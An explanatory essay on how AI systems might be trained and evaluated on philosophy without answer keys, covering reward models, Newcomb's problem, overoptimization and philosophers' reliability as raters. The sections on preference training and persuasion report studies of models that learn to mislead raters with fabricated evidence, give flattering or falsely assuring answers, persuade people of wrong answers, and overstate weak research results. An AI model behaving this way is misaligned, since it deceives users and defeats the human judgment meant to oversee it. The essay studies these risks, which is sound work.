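# Training and evaluating AI philosophical reasoning without ground-truth answers

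## What a training signal is, and why philosophy lacks an obvious one

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by making attempts and adjusting to some measure of how good each attempt was, called a training signal. In mathematics and programming, a computer can supply this signal by checking whether a proof is correct or a program works. Philosophy has no such automatic check, so anyone who wants an AI system to reason well about ethics, free will or rational choice has to find something else to score, and then ask whether a higher score means better philosophy or only philosophy that the scorer likes.

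The problem matters to people worried about AI risks as well as to philosophers. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out that current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models tend to do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check by experiment or proof. They argue that much of the work of reducing AI risks involves such questions.

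### Training from feedback

Training begins with imitation. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how a model is given a passage with its last word missing and must predict that word. Because the missing word is known, the error in each guess can be measured, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the right word more probable next time. Developers usually then train the model on a smaller set of exemplary answers that people wrote for the purpose. A training signal is the score or comparison that training pushes a model to improve, and in both stages it is closeness to what somebody wrote. A model that imitates philosophy journals and internet forums learns how arguments there usually continue, but it learns which arguments are good only to the extent that the surrounding text reflects their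 quality.

Comparisons between answers give a different signal. Human raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to assign each answer a score r that fits their choices. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. InstructGPT, an early product of the method, took about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes of practice, according to the 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* by Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. The method suits what the textbook of CeSIA,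 a French centre for AI safety, calls fuzzy tasks, where people may recognise what they want but be unable to write down a rule for it.

A verifier is a procedure that reliably tells correct outputs from incorrect ones, so no rater is needed. For example, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, and a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the expected output. The model attempts a problem many times, the verifier passes or fails each attempt, and training makes attempts like the passing ones more likely. Because nobody has to read the attempts, a model can make millions of them. A wrong proof also fails however elegant it is.

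A good verifier comes very close to measuring correctness. A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants. It tracks what raters approved of, and raters can approve of a bad argument.

### Questions without an answer key

AI has advanced fastest on tasks with verifiers. In mathematics, AI systems now prove famous conjectures, and proof checkers confirm the steps. AI has done less well on open-ended work, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between the two. It cites an experiment in which all three of its authors took part, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In it, AI agents received the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model access for each question. The researchers who wrote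 the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the graders rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other faults, the agents had tested their ideas on small hand-made datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The experiment covered only two papers, the graders knew that a machine had written the submissions, and the models date from mid-2026. Philosophical questions offer even less to check against than this research, which included experiments.

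*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a "conceptual question" as one that has no realistically accessible ground truth but on which people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Lacking accessible ground truth means that there is no independently known correct answer to score against and no widely accepted method for settling the question. The definition leaves open whether a true answer exists. Whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory is a conceptual question. How many hairs Julius Caesar had on the day of his murder is not, because no amount of debate would help answer it. A subject often contains both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. In voting theory, for example, whether a set of axioms contradicts itself can be settled by proof, but which axioms a fair voting rule ought to satisfy is a conceptual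 question.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is an unusually pure conceptual question because the two sides agree on all the facts of the case. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor has already predicted that the agent will take only that box, and nothing if the predictor has predicted that the agent will take both. The agent knows all this.

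| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument from dominance is that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one whatever the forecast was, as you can see by comparing the amounts in each column.

The argument for taking one box is based on expected value. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p. Someone who takes one box can expect p × $1,000,000, and someone who takes both can expect $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. At p = 0.99, these come to $990,000 and $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

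Causal decision theorists answer that this calculation uses the wrong probabilities. The choice is evidence about what the opaque box contains, but it doesn't affect the contents. Let q be the probability that the million is already there. Nothing the agent does now can change q, so taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. One-boxers reply that people who reason as they do end up with more money. Two-boxers grant this and say that the game rewards irrationality. Some add that a rational person would develop a disposition to take one box beforehand, though taking one box is still irrational at the time of the choice.

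In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of academic philosophers, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% gave some other response. The preference for two boxes was stronger among 48 decision theorists in the same poll, of whom 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online commentary that nonetheless calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong".

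A developer could build a game like Newcomb's problem, let a model play it thousands of times against a good predictor, and train the model on its winnings. The model would very likely learn to one-box. That result wouldn't settle the philosophical dispute, because two-boxers already accept that one-boxers win more money. They deny that winning more in this game shows that the choice was rational. A developer who uses the payout as the training signal is therefore taking the one-boxers' side.

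### What a signal might aim at

The most direct training target is the true answer. For Newcomb's problem, somebody would write an answer key that marks "two boxes" (or "one box") correct, and train the model to match it. The training would work technically, but the model would learn the view of whoever wrote the key. Using the majority view among philosophers doesn't obviously improve the key. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, their paper on the 2020 poll of philosophers, Bourget and Chalmers decline to offer the results as guidance about the truth, because they find it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

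Some related questions do have answer keys. For the decision-theory part of their 2026 index, Cooper and Oesterheld's group wrote 407 multiple-choice questions that test reasoning about such situations, and kept them separate from 130 that ask about a model's attitudes. They score only the 407, and one leading model, Claude Fable 5, gets 98% of them right. So a model can answer nearly all of these questions correctly without settling whether to take the second box.

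A signal could instead reward good reasoning whatever the answer, as a teacher might give high marks to essays on both sides of a question. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they argue that the causal dominance principle behind the standard argument is false, give counterexamples to it, and offer a new argument. Grading only the conclusion would give their argument the same score as the one they reject, while grading the reasoning could give the two different scores.

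In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog proposes grading AI systems on philosophical skill rather than agreement with the grader, while allowing that a sufficiently wrong conclusion is evidence of bad reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that the ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case skill could keep improving without the answers converging. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people do seem to have philosophical knowledge that formal skill alone can't explain, such as the knowledge that logical positivism is false. How reassuring this is depends on how sure one is of the examples.

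The target might instead be the answer people would accept on reflection, given enough time, information and exposure to opposing arguments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed this idea as "human-like philosophy". For Newcomb's problem, the target would be what someone would choose after months with the literature. That answer could still be wrong, since people can remain mistaken after long reflection, and two people who reflect equally long may choose differently.

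Realists and anti-realists about philosophical questions both need a training signal. A realist holds that the questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and needs a signal because we can't check those answers directly. In the 2020 poll, 62% of philosophers leaned toward realism about morality and 26% toward anti-realism. An anti-realist may think that moral truth consists in what we would value under idealized conditions. Bentham's Bulldog infers that this would make an AI's task easier, since what people would care about in a given setting is verifiable. That inference seems too quick, because nobody has lived under the idealized conditions, and deciding which conditions count as ideal is itself a conceptual question. Even an anti-realist who thinks there is nothing to get right will want to distinguish views that rest on confusion from views that don't, and a model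 can't learn to do that without a signal.

### Scoring a model and training it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways evaluation helps to automate a kind of work. Developers can train directly on the evaluation, or they can use it only to check whether a change helped, and then try something else. The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a measurement tool. In August 2026, the best model scored 73.6 on it, against a ceiling its makers put at about 91.

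A score can be good enough for measurement and fail as a training target. Suppose raters give high marks to essays that discuss objections, and that discussing objections goes along with careful thought in essays written without these marks in mind. Ranking those essays by their marks would work tolerably well. But training a model on the marks favours the easiest way to earn them, which may be to add a paragraph answering objections that nobody makes. The marks may then stop indicating careful thought, because the correlation held among essays that weren't written to earn them. Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy so hard that it goes up while the thing it stood for stops improving or gets worse.

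Leike accepted that any proxy for research quality can be over-optimized, but still thought some proxies were useful to optimize for a while. In philosophy it is hard to tell when to stop. A mathematician can notice that a reward model's scores are rising while fewer proofs pass the proof checker, but a philosopher can only check a reward model against people's judgment, which is what it learned from. Developers also optimize a score they reserve for measurement, though more slowly, if they try twenty training recipes and release the one that scores best.

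### The evaluation-generation gap

Using raters to train a model beyond their own ability depends on the evaluation-generation gap, the claim that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Leike defended this claim as a very general principle. Many mathematical puzzles are slow to solve but quick to check. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

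Leike's most relevant example was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and a dozen to review, yet two independent committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Kirgis and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the conference's experiments, because about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process ran again. Both readings are fair. If two committees each accepted a quarter of submissions at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time, so 77% agreement is better than chance, but not by much.

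The principle also has exceptions. Leike noted that writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He left open how much easier evaluation remains when the evaluator gets no feedback from the world, as when someone must judge a piece of code without running it. People evaluating philosophy almost never get such feedback. Evaluation can also take as much work as generation. In chess, for example, confirming that a move is the best one can take the same search as finding it. Philosophy may be similar, because an argument succeeds only if no objection defeats it, and an objection counts only if no reply meets it. Fully evaluating an argument may therefore take most of the work of doing the philosophy.

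On the other side, Bentham's Bulldog observes that it is easier to know that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level. That is surely right, although most readers who recognise Parfit's quality already knew his reputation. The observation also supports only the claim that good reasoning is easier to recognise than to produce. It doesn't extend to correct conclusions, since plenty of people admire Parfit and reject his. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 dataset of rated objections relies on a similarly limited assumption, that arguments are easier to judge than the conclusions they support.

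Whether language models are better at checking answers than producing them depends on the task. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), self-improvement methods rest on the unstated assumption that they are. It adds that this assumption is fragile because verifiers are imperfect, and that researchers have documented cases where models produce better than they check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to check its own answers made it better at producing them, but training it to produce answers did not make it better at checking them. If that carried over to philosophy, a model could learn to write better essays without becoming a better judge of them.

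The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had the opposite problem. For self-review, they sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds of revision, and the reviewers never accepted one. The reviewers identified many of the faults that human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and continued in the same direction.

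## Why sounding right is a dangerous thing to reward

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for cryptography and long-standing work on AI safety, thinks that training a model on people's ratings of how plausible its arguments seem gives little assurance of reaching the truth. This kind of training is the obvious plan if people recognise good philosophy more easily than they write it.

### Dai's argument

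Dai argues that humans start out philosophically confused, and that the philosophy they come to find plausible depends on the path they take. A student of analytic philosophy, a student of continental philosophy and someone raised in a non-Western tradition may each end up convinced of views the others reject. When two of these views contradict each other, at least one is false, so people often find false philosophy plausible.

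The other premise is that training makes a model do more of whatever raises its score. If a sound argument and a clever unsound one seem equally plausible to raters, both get the same rating, and training does not favour the sound one. A model trained this way might still reach true conclusions, but its high scores would not be evidence that it had.

Even if all this is true, people may still find truths plausible more often than falsehoods. Traditions may also disagree partly because they address different questions. The argument therefore depends on whether plausible claims are still more likely to be true when a model is optimized to produce them.

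Dai would instead train the model in some other way, have an independent reason to expect it to be good at philosophy, and use plausibility only to test for errors. Ideally, researchers would first understand metaphilosophy (what philosophy is and how it makes progress). Failing that, Dai was interested in a suggestion to train models in environments where good philosophy helps them achieve something else. Keeping plausibility out of training preserves some of its value as a warning, because an absurd conclusion is informative when the model wasn't trained to please readers. But passing the test doesn't confirm much, because by Dai's own premise many false philosophies would pass it.

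Dai's essay *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with a well-known failure of image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which drew convincing pictures of people whose hands had six fingers or two thumbs. Philosophy shares some of the causes Dai lists, since good examples are scarce and make up a small part of the training data. But people can't check philosophy as quickly as they can see that a hand is wrong. They understand how hands work but have no good explicit account of the principles of philosophy, and they can't produce more good philosophy as easily as developers can photograph more hands.

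One commenter objected that people would notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy and wouldn't give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But Dai worries about a later stage, when models are no longer obviously incompetent, seem to have improved more than they have, and begin to be trusted. The commenter also asked why philosophy deserved special attention when economic policies can look good and be bad too. Dai answered that a society can probably recover from bad economic policies.

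### What preference training does to models

Researchers can test the argument on questions that do have answers, by comparing what convinces people with what is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with two tasks. In one, a small model read a long passage, answered a two-choice question about it and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models on scores meant to imitate human judgment, then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

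| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. For the middle row, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports the change as a fall of 1.8 points. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more convincing.

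These numbers now look unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They corrected and reran only one of the experiments, and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but the study most often cited for this effect is now weak evidence for it.

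*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that doesn't depend on that code. It studied small models acting as shopping assistants, before and after training for user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed that the feature was there in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When it had been told that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The study also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it "believed". The results suggested that training had mostly weakened the link between these probabilities and the model's claims, without making the probabilities much less accurate. A shop assistant has an unusually strong incentive to say yes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to philosophy. However, the case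 where the assistant lacked the answer is the closer parallel, and false assurance rose by more percentage points there.

OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The paper also cites an analysis of preference data in which raters tended to favour answers that matched a user's existing beliefs. If raters of philosophical answers do the same, a model could raise its score by learning to give utilitarian answers to utilitarians.

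### How persuasive models are

Persuasion experiments come closer to rewarding plausibility directly, because they measure how much a conversation changes someone's opinion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 political conversations to predict changes in opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one the reward model rated most persuasive. Among the open models they tested, this selection raised the effect on opinions by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

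Both changes are small, and choosing among a dozen replies is light optimization. The mechanism may matter more than the size. Telling a model to make things up led to more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation did predict persuasion, so the inaccuracy may have been a by-product of saying more. A signal can therefore reduce accuracy by rewarding something else, such as the number of claims, without rewarding falsehood itself.

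*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) used quiz questions to tell good persuasion from bad. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a partner argued for one of two options. The partner was either a person paid for successful persuasion or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Partner argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a person |
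|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer as when it argued for the right one, though part of the reason may be that agreement with correct answers was already near its maximum. Rewarding a model for winning agreement would reinforce its ability to persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones. The quiz takers became less responsive to Claude over repeated questions, but not to the human persuaders.

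Later models have beaten much stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners that compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners could hardly tell when AI was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

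Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A rating taken right after reading would therefore include a lot of conviction that doesn't last.

All of this concerns politics and trivia, where much of the persuasion comes from facts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is closer to philosophy. Its chatbot was instructed to raise people's ratings of an immoral act if they started low and lower them if they started high. According to the title, the changes lasted. If a chatbot can move people either way on the same moral question, its success doesn't depend on which direction is right.

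### The overoptimization curve

The harm from optimizing an imperfect score depends on how strongly one optimizes it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a large reward model in place of human raters and calling its score "gold". The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold score.

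Their simplest method was best-of-n: generate n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. The distance this moves the output from the original model's is d, the square root of a statistical measure called KL divergence. For best-of-n, that measure equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and choosing among 60,000 gives about 3.2. The gold score followed the curve

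R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and β is how quickly the small model's errors reduce that gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), returns to its starting value at d = α/β, and then falls below it, while the small model's own score keeps rising. The researchers chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning the formula becomes d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

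Random error alone wouldn't produce the fall. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances V and N. An answer that scores x above average then has an expected quality of x × V/(V + N) above average. If V and N are equal, then on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, however strong the optimization. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a judge whose scores correlate at 0.5 with quality. Selecting answers with this judge gives half the improvement that a perfect judge would give, even with 4,096 candidates to choose from. Quality falls only if the errors get worse in the answers that optimization finds. Unlike random changes in a rater's mood, a liking for confident prose can cause this, because a model can keep making its prose more confident.

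In philosophy, even the gold score measures only approval, so a model could reach the top of the curve and still be wrong.

### Replies to Dai

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* proposes relying on the evaluation-generation gap. The best human judges would act as raters, and methods such as AI debate would later extend what they can evaluate. Dai commented that human evaluations don't seem safe when "subjected to superhuman optimization power", and that the methods for extending them have been underwhelming so far.

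The two rely on different comparisons. Evaluation may be easier than generation for the arguments people normally meet, but training searches for the unusual arguments that a judge gets wrong. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which defends the gap between evaluation and generation, acknowledges that selecting with an approximate judge raises expected quality without guaranteeing a correct result. The kind of gap also matters. *The Future of Facts* distinguishes a computational gap, where a solution is easier to check than to find, from an aesthetic one, where people recognise Shakespeare's brilliance but can't match it. In philosophy, checking whether a conclusion follows involves the computational gap, while recognising depth, as readers do with Parfit, looks more like the aesthetic one.

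Better raters should help. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so knowledge offered some protection, though not much. Collecting more ratings has limited returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the improvement were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

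The remaining reply is to optimize less. Carlsmith argues that the concepts guiding an AI need to withstand only the optimization it applies to them, and the same could be said of a training signal. Aouad and colleagues give a rule for limiting optimization, which is to let the KL divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimizing less is reasonable for modest improvements, where plausibility and quality probably still rise together. But even if a developer could tell when to stop, stopping early would not produce philosophy far beyond what the raters can judge.

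Dai has also suggested training one model purely to persuade, then somehow removing what it learned from a second model, so that the second model loses persuasive techniques that aren't valid reasoning. But valid reasoning persuades people too, so this might also remove some of it.

### Three questions to ask of any signal

One can test whether style alone raises an argument's score by rewriting it to be longer, more confident or more fashionable, keeping its reasoning the same, and scoring it again. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) ran a similar test on models judging 2,939 personal dilemmas from Reddit. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial edits but changed with the narrator's point of view. Correcting for one known bias may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024)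 reports that correcting for length didn't relieve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

One test of a reward signal is whether it would have rewarded a past error. Logical positivism once seemed plainly right to many able philosophers, and training a model on their plausibility ratings would have taught it to defend positivism. A good signal might still have given a careful positivist high marks for skill, but it would not have scored the positivist above the critics whose objections later prevailed. Today's raters know how that dispute ended, so a fair test would need a judge without that knowledge, perhaps a model trained only on older texts.

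*Proof-Carrying Cognition* requires that a verifier still track quality after a model has trained on it, and says that human raters, reward models and judge models all fail this requirement under enough training pressure. To find out how much is enough, researchers can train on the signal in a field where they know the answers but withhold them, or have a slower and better-informed panel score the model's work before and after training. If the score used for training rises and the panel's doesn't, training has gone too far. If both rise, that is encouraging but weaker evidence, because the panel may share the raters' weaknesses.

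## How reliable professional philosophers are as judges

A developer who wants better raters than the general public would probably hire philosophers, who know the literature and already mark essays and referee papers. They count as experts at a given task only if their training has made them reliably better at it than other educated people.

Philosophers make at least three kinds of judgment that matter here. They judge cases, such as whether it would be permissible to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. They judge the truth of theories such as consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. They also assess reasoning, for example by noticing that an argument assumes its conclusion. A philosopher could be excellent at assessing reasoning but no better than anyone else at judging cases.

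### The expertise defence

In the 2000s, researchers began asking ordinary people about the imaginary cases that philosophers use as evidence. People's answers often changed with things that shouldn't matter, such as which case they read first. Many philosophers replied that the researchers had surveyed the wrong people, because training makes philosophers' intuitions about cases more reliable. This reply is known as the expertise defence. Timothy Williamson supports it in *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof* (2011), where he argues that trained philosophers are likely to pay closer attention to the details of a case and to which ones are relevant.

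*Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* (2010), by Jonathan Weinberg and three co-authors, questions whether philosophers are expert judges of cases. Psychologists who study expertise find that practice works best when people get prompt, clear feedback, as chess players do when they lose a game and weather forecasters do when they see whether it rains. A philosophy student who gives an unusual verdict on a case learns only that teachers and classmates disagree. The lack of ground-truth answers therefore makes it hard to train people in philosophy, as well as models.

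Philosophers get better feedback on their reasoning than on their judgments about cases. A teacher can show a student that an argument's premises could all be true while its conclusion is false, and the student can see the error without taking the teacher's word for it. If expertise depends on feedback, philosophers should be better at assessing reasoning than at judging cases.

### Order and framing effects

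Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested the defence directly in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave pairs of moral cases to 324 philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 non-academics, and varied the order. In one pair, a person could save five people in one case by diverting a trolley onto a track where it would kill one, and in the other by pushing someone into its path.

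The order of the cases affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups. People who read about pushing first were more likely to treat the two cases alike. The philosophers then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing them as a side effect. The order in which they had read the cases shifted their answers by roughly 15 percentage points. This is more troubling than the effect on their judgments about the cases, because philosophers are supposed to have settled views about such a famous doctrine.

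Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), added a framing test based on a well-known problem about an epidemic. The test describes the same choice in two ways, counting either the people a programme would save or the people who would die. Philosophers' choices shifted with the description at least as much as other academics' did. Making people wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't shrink the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

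Later work has been slightly more favourable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, though they did a little better than laypeople on some tests. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this advantage was too small to support the expertise defence in its usual form.

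Regina Rini objects in *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015) that familiar cases are a poor test. A philosopher who reads about a trolley problem may be recalling an old opinion or a classroom discussion, while a layperson is thinking about the case for the first time, so the two groups aren't doing the same task. Her objection is a good reason to use new cases, but it doesn't explain why the order of the questions influenced philosophers who reported stable opinions just as much. Recalling a settled opinion should protect against that effect.

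Joanna Demaree-Cotton replies differently in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), arguing that these effects leave most people's judgments unchanged. The arithmetic supports this. If order moves the share accepting a doctrine by 15 points, at least 15 out of 100 philosophers would have answered differently in the other order. If the doctrine is either true or false, each of them is wrong in one of the two orders, which guarantees an average error rate of only 7.5% across the two orders. The true rate could be far higher, but the experiments don't show that it is.

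Even a modest effect matters for training, because a model could learn to raise philosophers' ratings just by changing which example comes first or whether an essay counts lives saved or lives lost.

### What disagreement implies about reliability

Disagreement among philosophers limits how reliable they can be as a group, even if no one knows the right answers. If exactly one answer to a question is correct, the share of philosophers who are right can't be larger than the share who chose the most popular answer. In the 2020 PhilPapers poll, the philosophers who took a side on Newcomb's problem split 56% to 44% in favour of two boxes. So if one side is right, either 56% or 44% of them answered correctly, which is about as good as guessing at random.

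The same reasoning applies across several questions. The poll also asked about pushing the man off the bridge and about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

| Question | Larger side | Smaller side | Larger side's share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes, 39% | One box, 31% | 56% |
| Teletransporter | Death, 40% | Survival, 35% | 53% |
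| Man on the bridge | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% | 72% |

The last column averages 60%. Philosophers who took sides on these questions were therefore right at most 60% of the time on average, if the larger side was always right, and only 40% of the time if it was always wrong.

This is a limit on the average, and some philosophers could be right about all three, but they are hard to identify. Specialists are the obvious candidates, and most decision theorists in the poll favoured two boxes. That may be because they understand the problem better, because people who find causal reasoning natural are more likely to enter the field, or because graduate school teaches the view along with the subject. We can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right.

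Agreement among philosophers doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. About 80% of those polled accepted that there is an external world and that we can know about it. This is consistent with 80% reliability but doesn't establish it, because a whole profession can share a mistake. On the other hand, surveys like this understate what philosophers know, because they ask about open disputes and leave out matters nobody argues about any more. Some of the disagreement may also come from philosophers interpreting a question differently, in which case both sides could be right about the question they had in mind.

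Polling more philosophers helps less than one might hope. Suppose the roughly 750 people who took a side on Newcomb's problem had reached their views independently, and each had a 56% chance of being right. Two-boxers lead by about 86 votes, which would make the odds in favour of two-boxing more than a million to one. Hardly anyone, including two-boxers, would accept those odds. Philosophers read the same papers and learn from the same teachers, so their errors are likely to be correlated, and after the first hundred votes, each additional one adds very little information.

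None of this is much evidence about how well philosophers assess reasoning, since one-boxers and two-boxers can agree that a particular argument for two boxes is invalid. There is also some direct evidence of skill. In *Philosophical Temperament* (2010), Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that people with philosophical training did better than others with similar levels of education on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. Philosophy may attract people who are good at such puzzles rather than train them to be, but which is true doesn't matter to a developer hiring raters. However, the puzzles have right answers, while assessing a philosophical argument often means deciding how much an objection matters. Agreement between raters on that harder task has to be measured separately.

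### Philosophers judging machine-written philosophy

The first well-known experiment tested whether experts could recognise a philosopher's own words. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, then asked judges to pick out Dennett's answer to each question from among four of the model's. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, well above the 20% that guessing would achieve but far below the 80% that the researchers had expected.

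The judges were trying to identify Dennett's answers, and a shallow answer could sound like Dennett while an excellent one sounded like someone else. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research, therefore goes further than the experiment did when it takes the result to show that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning.

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 philosophers at American universities for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, and some of them tried GPT-4 during the interview. None thought that models at the time could reliably help with work that requires critical thinking. The philosophers, who knew they were judging a machine, called the models "bland", "boring" and "cowardly", and complained that the models wouldn't commit to a view or pursue a question on their own.

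*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study in China, compared open opinions with blind ratings. The study recruited 16 philosophy scholars and students as raters. Each year, they proposed questions they thought would best separate human answers from AI ones. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one randomly chosen question, and a current model answered all of them. The raters then scored the answers from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them, for accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigour, depth and originality.

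| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

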